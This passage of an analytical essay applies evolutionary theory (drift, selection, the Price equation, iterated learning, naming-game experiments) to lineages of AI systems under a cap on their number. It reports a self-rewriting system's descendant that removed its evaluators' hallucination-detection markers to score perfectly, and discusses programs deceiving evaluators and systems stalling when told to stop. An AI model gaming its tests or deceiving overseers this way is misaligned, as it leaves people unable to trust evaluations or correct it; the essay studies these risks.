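The fall from 22 to 6.2 comes from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction, by a random amount of up to half the gap. Selection plays no part in it, because there is only one variant to choose from. Choosing among ten variants accounts only for the further fall to 3.9. Lo and Zhao's results are therefore stronger evidence for the speed of designed change than for the strength of selection among candidates. They do show that a lineage can adapt without a better lineage replacing it, and a cap on the number of lineages does not slow that kind of change.

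Lo and Zhao prove that if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, producing more variants only brings the lineage to that behaviour sooner. They give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect invented tool use. Removing them gave it a real advantage in that test, although nobody wanted this behaviour.

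### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use the role of design to challenge Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AIs. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how faithfully individuals pass on their traits. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of on accident. (On that dimension, a cap tight enough to produce drift would make AI development less Darwinian.)

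Boudry and Friederich see several differences between the evolution of AI systems and typical biological evolution. Engineers replace whole designs, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so the lineages of AI systems soon mix. Above all, people with foresight influence which changes arise and decide which ones survive. Boudry and Friederich think this selection matters most, and they compare it to domestication. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek as a result. Dogs competed intensely to breed, but this did not favour selfishness, because breeders selected for other traits.

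Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. For example, an army could breed them for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that "evolvable AI" systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

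Boudry and Friederich have a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfishness, but their argument gives no reason to expect weak selection. A breeder who lets only the two gentlest dogs in a litter reproduce is selecting very strongly, and would do so equally well in a small kennel. If AI development resembles domestication, the selection coefficient s is large, and whoever does the selecting mostly determines the outcome, even under a tight cap.

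Borrowing between developers is a bigger problem for the formula, which assumes that a variant spreads only when its carriers leave successors. When traits spread by imitation instead, as Hendrycks expects, N is at best the number of sources that developers imitate, and nobody has measured that number.

### A branching tree of designs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, builds design into the theory from the start. His individuals are programs that write their own successors. Program m produces program n with probability Qₙₘ, and nobody controls that probability directly. What humans control is fitness, fₘ, the computing resources they allocate to m's descendants. If yₘ is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of program n in the next is

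yₙ(next) = the sum over all m of Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ

Biological mutations can reverse, so a population can return to an earlier type. Harris assumes that redesigned programs almost never return to an earlier design. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and each generation moves one step further from the root.

In this model, fitness can fall forever if each program can write only one successor and each successor is slightly worse than the last, because humans then have nothing better to choose. A program's long-run success therefore depends on its descendants. Harris measures it with a *lineage exponent*, the factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. This is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of the descendants alive in each generation. For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of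 2, because it quadruples every two generations. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 will eventually overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5.

Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness does rise. One, which he calls *η-locking* (η is the Greek letter eta), requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges on that limit, and almost all of the population ends up arbitrarily close to it.

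The proof compares growth rates. Suppose η is 0.2 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation, and everything else grows more slowly. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with higher fitness multiply by at most 2, but at least a fifth of their offspring are locked copies, which leaves a factor of at most 1.6 for the rest. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same reasoning works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999.

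High fitness here means only that humans allocate a lot of resources to a program's descendants. Harris also considers programs that gain resources partly through real capability and partly by deceiving their evaluators. If the two contributions add up and evolve independently, locking drives both to their maximum. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss AIs that hide selfish aims from the people selecting them. They argue that such hiding presupposes selfishness, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect it to build up over generations without designers stopping it. Harris gives one possible reason, that evaluators reward successful deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

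He also lists what the model leaves out, including communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages. Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 models that combine the weights of several parents, so merging already happens.

### Ten slots on the tree

Harris's model tracks proportions, so a new design can start at a billionth of the population and grow steadily. But in a population with ten slots, the smallest nonzero share is a tenth.

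Suppose one system in ten acquires a design that is 10 per cent fitter than the other nine. The company refills all ten slots by a lottery weighted by fitness, and each copy of the new design has a one-in-ten chance of being locked. The chance that the next generation contains any locked copy is about 10 per cent. A single locked copy then has about a 21 per cent chance of taking over, so the design takes over by this route only about once in fifty times. The unlocked successors are different designs and may be worse. Because the tree never leads back to an earlier program, the population may have lost the fitter design permanently.

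A single new design would face similar odds in a population with a thousand slots, but that population would try out a hundred times as many designs per generation as one with ten. Once a good locked design became common there, chance would be unlikely to remove it, whereas with ten slots even a common design is at risk. Among ten systems, a 1 per cent advantage is also effectively neutral. Harris's population approaches the highest reachable fitness, but a population of ten would more likely drift among designs within about 10 per cent of the best it had found, and would sometimes lose the best design too. Under a cap on the number of systems, a system's share of computing power could still grow, which matters because fitness in Harris's model is an allocation of computing resources.

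All these finite-population effects depend on slots being filled by lottery. If the company can measure fitness accurately, it can give all ten slots to the best design. It can also save that design's weights and return to them if later versions do worse. This has the same effect as locking, without the risk of losing the locked copy. How much a cap of ten would weaken selection therefore depends largely on how noisy the company's tests are and whether it keeps its old versions.

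## How fast values change under a cap, and in which direction

A company that keeps to a cap of ten systems will still replace them many times, and any replacement can bring in a new variant. How fast the systems' values change therefore depends on both how often new variants arise and how likely each one is to take over. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) reviews a family of models that multiply these two quantities.

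### Neutral variants replace one another at the mutation rate

Suppose each new system has a small probability μ, the mutation rate, of acquiring a variant that makes no difference to how often the company copies it. In a population of N systems, an average of Nμ such variants arise per generation. Each takes over with probability 1/N, so neutral variants replace one another at a rate of

Nμ × 1/N = μ

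Population size doesn't affect how often neutral variants take over. If one new system in a hundred acquires a neutral variant, a population of ten gets a new variant every ten generations, and a tenth of these variants spread to the whole population. A population of a thousand gets ten new variants every generation, but only a thousandth of them spread that far. In both cases, a variant takes over about once every hundred generations.

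Tracing ancestry backwards gives the same answer. All the systems running in the distant future will descend from a single line of ancestors, one per generation. Each step along that line has probability μ of a neutral change, regardless of how many other systems are running at the time, and every such change ends up in the whole population. This argument also holds when mutations are common, which is useful because an AI system's successor probably differs from it in many small ways.

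The result is usually associated with Motoo Kimura, who used it in 1968 to argue that most evolutionary change in molecules is neutral. McCandlish and Stoltzfus found that Sewall Wright had already stated it in 1938, although nobody seems to have cited him for it, and that King and Jukes published the first fully explicit derivation in 1969. The result appealed to biologists because any given protein seemed to evolve at a remarkably constant rate, and a rate that depends only on mutation could explain this constancy much more easily than one that also depends on population size and selective advantage.

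A copy cap does not slow neutral change. A value that has no effect on which systems a company copies will change as fast among ten systems as among ten million. Rules that reduced the number of heritable changes per year would slow neutral change, for instance by limiting how often a company may build a successor or by requiring it to copy stored weights exactly.

### Favoured variants slow down and disfavoured ones speed up

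Population size cancels out of the replacement rate only for neutral variants. In a large population, a variant with a small advantage s has about a 2s probability of taking over, regardless of population size. Such variants therefore replace existing ones at a rate of roughly Nμ × 2s, which grows in proportion to N.

The table below uses Kimura's fixation formula for a haploid Wright-Fisher population. It assumes that each kind of variant arises in one of every 100,000 new systems, and that favoured variants reproduce 5 per cent more than the existing kind and disfavoured variants 5 per cent less.

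| New variant | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured (s = 0.05) | Once in 66,000 generations (1.5 times the neutral rate) | Once in 1,050 generations (95 times the neutral rate) |
| Neutral (s = 0) | Once in 100,000 generations | Once in 100,000 generations |
| Disfavoured (s = −0.05) | Once in 163,000 generations (0.6 times the neutral rate) | Practically never |

Cutting the population from a thousand to ten makes replacement by favoured variants about 63 times slower, because a hundred times fewer of them arise, though each is about 1.6 times as likely to take over. Disfavoured variants practically never take over in a population of a thousand, but in a population of ten they do so at about 0.6 times the neutral rate. Among ten systems, about two replacements worsen reproduction for every five that improve it.

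The cap slows the spread of traits that help a system get copied and lets some traits that hinder copying spread. Both effects are welcome to someone who worries about selection for selfish values, but they also apply to good traits that a company deliberately selects for. If the company prefers honest systems by 5 per cent, honesty also spreads 63 times more slowly.

These models assume that each new variant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. For diploid organisms, McCandlish and Stoltzfus give the rule of thumb that 8N²μ must be much smaller than 1, and they note that even fruit flies probably violate the assumption. The haploid equivalent is roughly 2N²μ. With one new variant per thousand copies, that is 0.2 for ten systems, which is tolerable, but 2,000 for a thousand systems. Many favoured variants would then compete at once, and most would lose to a rival unless engineers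 merged them. Extra population helps selection less under those conditions, so a factor like 63 probably overstates how much a cap would slow favoured change in AI systems.

### Selection and transmission

The *Price equation* separates two things that can move a population's average value. Harris derives it for a population of biological organisms, but it applies equally to AI systems. Let z be any measurable trait and f the fitness of the system that has it. Then

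change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z) among the copies

Here f̄ is average fitness and z′ is the expected trait of a parent's successor. The first term, the covariance, measures selection and is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the transmission term, which Harris calls the mutation term. It measures the average difference between successors and their parents, with each parent counted once for each time the company copies it.

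In the ten-system example, five systems stall, five comply, and a stalling system is twice as likely to be copied. Selection alone raises the expected share of stalling systems from 50 to 66.7 per cent, so the first term is +16.7 points. Suppose the company then gives every copy safety training, which makes 30 per cent of the stalling copies compliant. The second term is therefore −20 points, and the expected share of stalling systems falls to 46.7 per cent, even though selection strongly favours stalling.

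If f is the number of successors each system actually leaves, luck enters through the first term, the covariance between a disposition and reproduction. Even when nobody favours a disposition, this covariance may be positive one month and negative the next. These swings are drift, and a cap makes them larger. A cap does not change the second term, transmission, because safety training that corrects 30 per cent of stalling copies will do so whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. With a cap of one, there are no other systems to select from, so all change comes through transmission.

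Transmission can affect which designs win in a very large population too. Harris illustrates this with a biological model in which mutations scatter offspring around their parents. A type that reproduces very well may lose to a mediocre one if most of its mutated offspring do badly. In a version with two traits, a peak half as high as its rival but ten times as wide wins if a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide. (Harris does not think this model suits AI systems, since it assumes mutations are as likely to go one way as the other.)

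Biologists long doubted that mutation could steer evolution at all. R. A. Fisher argued that mutation rates are tiny compared with selective advantages, so selection must overpower them. McCandlish and Stoltzfus reply that this reasoning applies to populations which already contain plenty of variation. If a population has to wait for each new variant, the odds that one variant will be the next to take over instead of another are

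(ratio of their mutation rates) × (ratio of their fixation probabilities)

Doubling how often a variant arises therefore has the same effect as doubling its chance of success. Suppose one change gives a 10 per cent advantage and another gives 5 per cent but arises three times as often. In a large population the 5 per cent change is more likely to take over first, by odds of about three to two. McCandlish and Stoltzfus cite experiments on a laboratory population of viruses in which both factors affected the outcome.

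### The long-run odds between two variants

Over a long enough period, a population may switch back and forth between two variants many times. Call them A and B, and let B have the advantage. When every system carries A, the rate of switching to B is Nμ(A→B) times the fixation probability of B, where μ(A→B) is the probability that a successor of an A system carries B. The rate of switching back has the same form. Switches in the two directions must alternate, so in the long run they are equally frequent, and the population spends more time with whichever variant is harder to displace:

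time with B / time with A = [μ(A→B) / μ(B→A)] × [fixation probability of B / fixation probability of A]

The first bracket is the mutation bias. In the Moran model, dividing one fixation probability by the other leaves exactly rᴺ⁻¹, where r = 1 + s. In the Wright-Fisher model the second bracket is approximately

e²⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ˢ

*The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) derives this steady state by treating an evolving population like a physical system exchanging heat with its surroundings. Population size corresponds to inverse temperature, so a small population is like a hot system, and chance often moves it out of the states that selection favours. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) extends the result to other models and shows that, for the Wright-Fisher model,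 it stays accurate even when one variant reproduces about ten times as well as the other.

With an advantage of 1 per cent, the exponential factor is about 1.2 for ten systems and about 480 million for a thousand. The next table shows the resulting share of time that a population spends with the favoured variant when mutations away from it are as frequent as mutations towards it, three times as frequent, or ten times as frequent.

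| Mutation bias against the favoured variant | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 per cent | 88 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |
| 3 to 1 | 29 per cent | 71 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |
| 10 to 1 | 11 per cent | 42 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |

When a cap neutralises a small selective advantage, the direction of change depends on any biases in how successors differ from their parents. A ten-to-one bias hardly matters among a thousand systems but almost completely decides the outcome among ten. The earlier evidence on descriptions of fine-tuned models suggests that such biases can be strong.

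All this depends on the advantage being small. If stalling systems are twice as likely to be copied, the factor for ten systems is 2⁹, or about 500, in the Moran model and roughly 260,000 in the Wright-Fisher model. To keep the two kinds of system in balance, safety training would have to turn stalling systems into compliant ones that many times as often as the reverse happened. The selection by test scores described earlier can produce a twofold advantage, and selection then outweighs drift even under a cap of ten.

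The relevant population size is again the effective one. Manhart and colleagues simulated a Wright-Fisher population whose size oscillated between 80 and 120, and the long-run odds matched those for a constant population of about 98. If the effective size is instead about 2, as the Hugging Face figures suggested for new derivatives, even doubling reproduction multiplies the odds by only about two to four.

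A mutation bias can also arise because there are more ways to have one trait than another. Suppose one design always stops when told to, and a hundred others each stall in some unusual situation. If mutation is equally likely to produce any of them, it favours stalling by a hundred to one. With a 1 per cent advantage per generation, the fully compliant design would need a population of more than about 230 just to be present half the time. Manhart and colleagues describe the general case, in which selection favours a few very fit types and mutation favours the far more numerous unfit ones. A value that engineers have to specify precisely seems especially likely to be lost in this way.

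Mutation may also push in a helpful direction. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* describes a case where it preserves a useful property of proteins, and safety training that reliably corrected bad dispositions would do the same for AI systems. Whichever way mutation pushes, a population at the steady state does not keep improving or declining. Sella and Hirsh found that beneficial and harmful replacements become equally frequent there, contrary to a common belief among biologists at the time. Large and small populations differ in how good their typical state is.

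### Chains of learners

People pass on a language only through the sentences they produce. A child hears some of these sentences, works out what language would produce them, and later produces sentences for the next child to learn from. Linguists call this *iterated learning*. It resembles a company training each model on the previous model's output, and it shows what happens when transmission alone drives change.

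Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each learner hears only the previous one. Every learner starts with the same *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing any speech. After hearing some, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks a language at random in proportion to them. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the probability that the latest learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used. This happens because the first speaker's influence is diluted at every step, while each learner applies the same prior again.

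Their example has two languages, A and B, that disagree about which objects a certain word applies to. Suppose the learners' prior gives A a probability of 75 per cent, the languages disagree on half of all objects, and speakers misapply the word 10 per cent of the time. Each learner observes one object and whether the speaker uses the word for it. If the chain begins with a speaker of B, the first learner has a 54 per cent chance of adopting A. The chance rises to 69 per cent for the second learner and 73 per cent for the third, and soon settles at 75 per cent.

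Many people would pick the most probable language instead of choosing at random. With the same numbers, a chain of such learners ends up speaking the first language about 92 per cent of the time, because each learner turns a moderate preference into a definite choice. Griffiths and Kalish show that the final result for these learners depends on the amount and accuracy of the evidence as well as the prior. With random choice, more evidence per learner only slows the approach to the prior.

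Two languages in a chain behave mathematically like two variants without selection. If 3 per cent of compliant systems' successors stall and 1 per cent of stalling systems' successors comply, the chance that a given system stalls converges to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The gap between the current chance and 75 per cent shrinks by 4 per cent per generation, halving about every 17 generations. These figures don't depend on the number of systems, provided neither disposition has an advantage. If nobody corrects it, a lineage that starts fully compliant will probably be stalling within a few dozen generations.

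*Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) shows that learning of this kind can be equivalent to drift in the Wright-Fisher model. Without any selection among words, the model reproduces the S-shaped curve that language changes often follow, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish. A variant with a steady advantage also spreads along an S-shaped curve. If a disposition spread this way through successive AI systems, the curve alone would not show that selection had caused it.

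For a language model, the counterpart of the prior would be everything that makes some behaviour easier to learn than others. Griffiths and Kalish define priors just as broadly for people and include limits on memory and knowledge from other domains. If successive models share an architecture and most of their training data, they probably share much of their prior too. But the theorem assumes that the learners follow Bayes' rule and that all have exactly the same prior, and neither is strictly true of language models. (Experiments on models trained on other models' output, described later, test how far the prediction holds.)

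### Language models rewriting programs

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to observe the biases of language models directly. They gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked for a changed version. If the new program was valid, it became the input for the next step, regardless of how well it would steer the agent. Each chain ran for 300 steps.

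They also reduced every program to its structure, meaning its arrangement of loops and conditions, and ignored details such as whether it turned the agent left or right. For comparison, they ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program with randomly generated code. Those chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 different structures on average.

Most of the language-model chains visited far fewer structures. In the main experiment, Gurkan and colleagues ran a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. The median chain visited about 10 structures, and 87 per cent of chains visited fewer than 20. Most chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up alternating between the same two programs.

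Small differences in wording had large and unpredictable effects. Under the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", 30 repeated chains visited an average of only 1.7 structures. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", they visited 140, almost as many as random mutation. Models also differed widely. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on visited up to 225 structures and 301 programs, while Claude Sonnet 4 in one case visited six programs and a single structure.

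Because the random chains used the same programming language and starting programs, these results are good evidence that the models' changes are far from random, but weaker evidence that the models move programs towards particular forms. A maximum of 301 programs in 300 steps implies that the count includes the starting program, so a chain with a single structure kept the structure it started with. Griffiths and Kalish point out that a chain with several states it can enter but never leave will end in one that depends on where it started, rather than converging to a shared prior.

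Telling the two apart requires checking whether chains from different starting points end up in the same place, but Gurkan and colleagues mostly counted how often a chain returned to its own earlier programs. They cite stronger evidence of a common destination from a study by Hintze and colleagues, in which AI systems repeatedly turned pictures into descriptions and back, and 700 separate loops converged on 12 visual themes.

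The study is also limited because it used one very restricted programming language, measured only the form of programs and not what they did, and ran each model only once when comparing models. The values of an AI system might behave quite differently from loops and conditions. Still, each chain is a population of one with no selection, so a random-walk model would predict wandering, but most of the chains did not wander far. If AI systems increasingly design their successors, the habits of the designing model could matter more than chance to where a capped lineage ends up.

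### Values that come in degrees

Most examples so far have had two dispositions, one of which eventually takes over. But many values are a matter of degree. An AI system may be more or less willing to defer to its operators, and its successors may be slightly more or less willing than it was. In that case nothing reaches fixation, and the average can keep moving indefinitely.

Suppose a company builds ten systems each round and keeps the two that do best on some criterion, such as sales. Willingness to defer has a correlation of only 0.1 with that criterion. Each new set of ten fully inherits the average traits of the two systems kept, and varies around that average with the same spread as the previous set.

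The best two of ten systems score, on average, about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on the criterion. If the criterion has a correlation of 0.1 with willingness to defer, selection raises their expected willingness to defer to about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean. Because two systems are a very small sample, drift typically moves their average willingness to defer about 0.7 standard deviations from its expected value, in either direction. In a single round, drift is typically more than five times as large as the effect of selection.

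Over many rounds, however, selection again accumulates faster than drift:

| Rounds | Total effect of selection | Typical drift | Chance that the value has moved the way selection pushes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.7 | 57 per cent |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 72 per cent |
| 31 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 84 per cent |
| 100 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 96 per cent |

Selection catches up with drift after about 31 rounds. That would take nearly eight years with a new generation every three months, or seven months if a company selects agents weekly. By then, drift has typically carried the value about four standard deviations from where selection alone would have taken it, so two companies with identical policies could end up with very different systems.

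Selection takes about three rounds to catch up with drift if the correlation is 0.3, and about 3,100 if it is 0.01. Population size also matters because it affects how many systems the company keeps. If the company kept the best 20 of 100, selection would move the average by about 0.14 standard deviations per round, hardly more than before, but drift would fall to about 0.22, so selection would catch up within three rounds. In this example, tightening the cap from 100 to 10 delays the point where selection dominates by roughly 28 rounds.

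This example assumes that engineers restore the same spread of variation every round, however few systems they kept, so the cap speeds up drift. Kimura's result that neutral change has the same long-run speed at any population size applies when variation comes only from inherited differences that build up over time. A small population then contains less variation, because all its members have a recent common ancestor, and this offsets the effect of the smaller sample. Companies that deliberately try out varied candidates are closer to this example than to Kimura's case.

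The example also assumes that successors do not differ from their parents in any consistent direction. Suppose instead that each round of retraining for commercial tasks makes systems 0.2 standard deviations less willing to defer. Selection adds only 0.13, so the expected willingness to defer falls by about 0.07 standard deviations per round, or more than two after 31 rounds. Changing the cap would alter how widely companies vary around that trend, but the 0.2 reduction per round would remain until somebody changed the retraining.

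## Group-size experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have run groups of language-model agents that have to settle on a shared word, and some of them varied the size of the group. Their results are the most direct measurements so far of a shift from drift to selection in AI systems. A word spreads when one agent picks it up from another in conversation, since the agents do not reproduce.

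### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the *naming game*, a standard way to study how conventions arise when nobody is in charge. The experimenter repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a short list. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), both agents gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees a record of its last five encounters but is not told that it belongs to a group. The standard group has 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the names are chosen from a list of ten letters.

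With three of the four models tested, the whole group had agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds to agree.

Some letters won much more often than others, so they were not interchangeable, even for models that showed no preference when their memory was empty. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with the letters Q and M in Llama 3.1. On their first turn, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third turn they chose it 56 per cent of the time, because the model did not treat the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time.

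A selective advantage can be hard to estimate in advance from tests of single agents. Such a test would have put M's advantage at zero, but the group would still have favoured M.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the prompt to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied that the models they questioned all answered as if they had a single partner. Locking in the first successful choice makes sense with one partner, but agents that did so would have kept a large group from agreeing. The objection matters a good deal for research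 on how human conventions arise, but less here, because a preference that comes from training data can still act as selection when agents interact.

### A speaker, a listener and a small bias

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, proposed a minimal model of such groups. Each of N agents holds a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible labels. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker draws a label according to its belief and says it. A randomly chosen listener then shifts its own belief towards what it heard:

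new belief = (1 − a) × old belief + a × message

The *adaptation rate*, a, lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.1 and a listener gives "Cat" a 50 per cent chance, hearing "Cat" raises that chance to 55 per cent. The *message size*, m, is the number of labels the speaker draws each time. When m is more than one, the listener moves towards the average of the draws.

Even if no agent prefers any label, the group can end up agreeing on one by chance. If the first speaker happens to say "Cat", the listener becomes slightly more likely to say "Cat" to another agent, and the word can spread through the group. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*. When a and m are both 1, the listener copies what it hears, and the model becomes much like the Moran model.

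The *bias*, h, tilts what speakers say towards one label by multiplying the odds of that label by eʰ. With h = 0.01, a speaker whose belief is evenly split says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. If the group starts evenly split, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/a))

This is Kimura's formula for a variant that starts in half of a haploid population, with mNh/a in place of Ns. The crossover from drift to selection comes where mNh/a is about 1, which gives a group size of

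a / (m|h|)

The crossover is at ten agents when h = 0.01, a = 0.1 and each message carries one label. The next table shows how often the favoured label should win with this tiny bias.

| Group size | One label per message, a = 0.1 | Four labels per message, a = 0.1 | One label per message, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 per cent | 69 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 8 | 69 per cent | 96 per cent | 60 per cent |
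| 24 | 92 per cent | 99.99 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 100 | 99.995 per cent | Practically always | 99.3 per cent |
| 800 | Practically always | Practically always | Practically always |

Longer messages reduce the effect of chance because the average of four draws is usually closer to the speaker's real belief than a single draw. Faster adaptation increases the effect because each draw moves the listener further. Whether drift or selection prevails therefore depends on more than the number of agents. Chance has the same effect on eight agents that exchange four labels at a time as on 32 agents that exchange one.

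The formula assumes that all agents hold similar beliefs, an assumption that works best when a is small. The formula fails at a = 1 because every agent is then certain of the last label it heard, and tilting the odds doesn't change a probability of 1.

### Eight agents and eight hundred

Tanaka tested the crossover with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The agents got no points, and there was no correct answer. In groups of eight, the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a weak preference for "Cat" was enough to make it win consistently. Results for other group sizes showed a gradual crossover.

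A second set of experiments measured drift itself. Tanaka gave groups of 2 to 32 agents three meaningless five-letter labels and tracked how far the group's average belief had moved from an even split, using the sum of the squared shares. That sum is 1/3 when the labels are level and 1 when everyone agrees. At the start, the model predicts that each message raises it by an average of

a²(1 − 1/K) / (mN²)

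where K is the number of labels. The N² arises because a single message changes one agent out of N, so it moves the group's average by an amount proportional to 1/N, and the measure squares that movement. Going from 2 agents to 32 should make early drift 256 times weaker per message, or 16 times weaker per round.

Early drift in both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, fell nearly as fast as 1/N², where N is the group size. The number of messages needed for agreement grew roughly as N², so the number of rounds grew in proportion to N, as the number of generations does in the Wright-Fisher model. In GPT-4o groups of four, drift also fell as 1/m, where m is the number of labels a speaker sent.

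Each point in the group-size comparison averages only five trials, so the exact exponents are uncertain. The labels in this comparison also had no intended favourite. The runs are therefore good evidence that chance has less effect in larger groups, but the evidence for the formula for which label wins comes mainly from the "Dog" and "Cat" experiment.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated Tanaka's set-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again found that different labels won in different runs. They then mixed newer models in one group, for example Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in equal numbers. Every agent began with a memory full of its own model's label, so the group started in complete disagreement. In all seven model families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With two models per group, the stronger model's label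 won 67 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the family. When the models came from different families but were about the same size, there was no clear winner.

In these mixed groups, the number of messages needed for agreement grew as about N to the power 1.3 or 1.4, more slowly than Tanaka's N². Going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the number of messages by 14 to 19, whereas N² growth would have multiplied it by 64. The mixture and the full memories may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that agents exaggerate majorities. An agent whose memory is 60 per cent "Cat" may say "Cat" 80 per cent of the time, so an early lead reinforces itself. Minegishi and colleagues estimate that larger models exaggerate more, and they think this is why those models prevail.

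In Kimura's model, a variant's advantage is the same whether it is rare or common. When a label instead gains an advantage by being common, selection favours no particular label at the start. Chance can decide which label gets ahead, and the agents' habits then make it the norm. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, affects how strong this selection is. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that low temperatures can amplify even a weak individual bias into a group norm, and that higher temperatures suppress the effect.

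### Words that win more often in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied group size more systematically in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4) and eleven word pairs that earlier research had linked to social bias, such as "man" and "woman" or "short" and "tall".

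Running ten thousand live agents would be very expensive, so they used simulated agents instead. An agent that remembers at most five encounters, with two possible words on each side, can be in only 1,365 memory states. They recorded the model's probability of saying each word in each state, so a simulated agent only has to look up its current state and draw a word using those probabilities. To check the method, they compared the probabilities with the words that Phi-4 actually produced in 64 memory states and found significant differences in four, about as many as expected by chance. Simulated groups also closely matched live ones in the three cases they compared.

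For every model and word pair, the favoured word won more often as the group grew. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6, 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent of runs at four increasing group sizes. In small groups, a word that got ahead early by luck filled most agents' memories within a few rounds, whereas in large groups early luck mostly averaged out before it could decide the outcome.

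Above a threshold group size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". This threshold is stricter than Tanaka's crossover, where his formula predicts that the favoured label still loses 27 per cent of runs. Under the formula, losses fall below one in a thousand only when the group is about seven times as large as at the crossover. If the formula held for these groups, a threshold of 10,000 would imply a crossover at roughly 1,400 agents, and a threshold of two would imply that selection prevailed at any size.

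A cap of ten agents would therefore have left some of these choices almost entirely to chance and had no effect on others. Even for the same model, the cap's effect could vary with the words.

The preferences of single agents also did not reliably predict which word a group would favour. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". In such cases, group size can affect which word selection favours, so a cap can change the direction of a preference as well as weaken it.

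Flint and colleagues also worked out what would happen in an infinitely large group, where chance plays no part. Agreement on either word is a possible resting state. For some word pairs only one of the two states is stable, and any small disturbance moves the group away from the other. For many pairs both are stable, and the outcome depends on where the group starts. All the groups started with empty memories, which always led a very large group to the same word, whereas luck could push a small group over to the other side. (With two word pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", large Llama groups often never agreed at all.)

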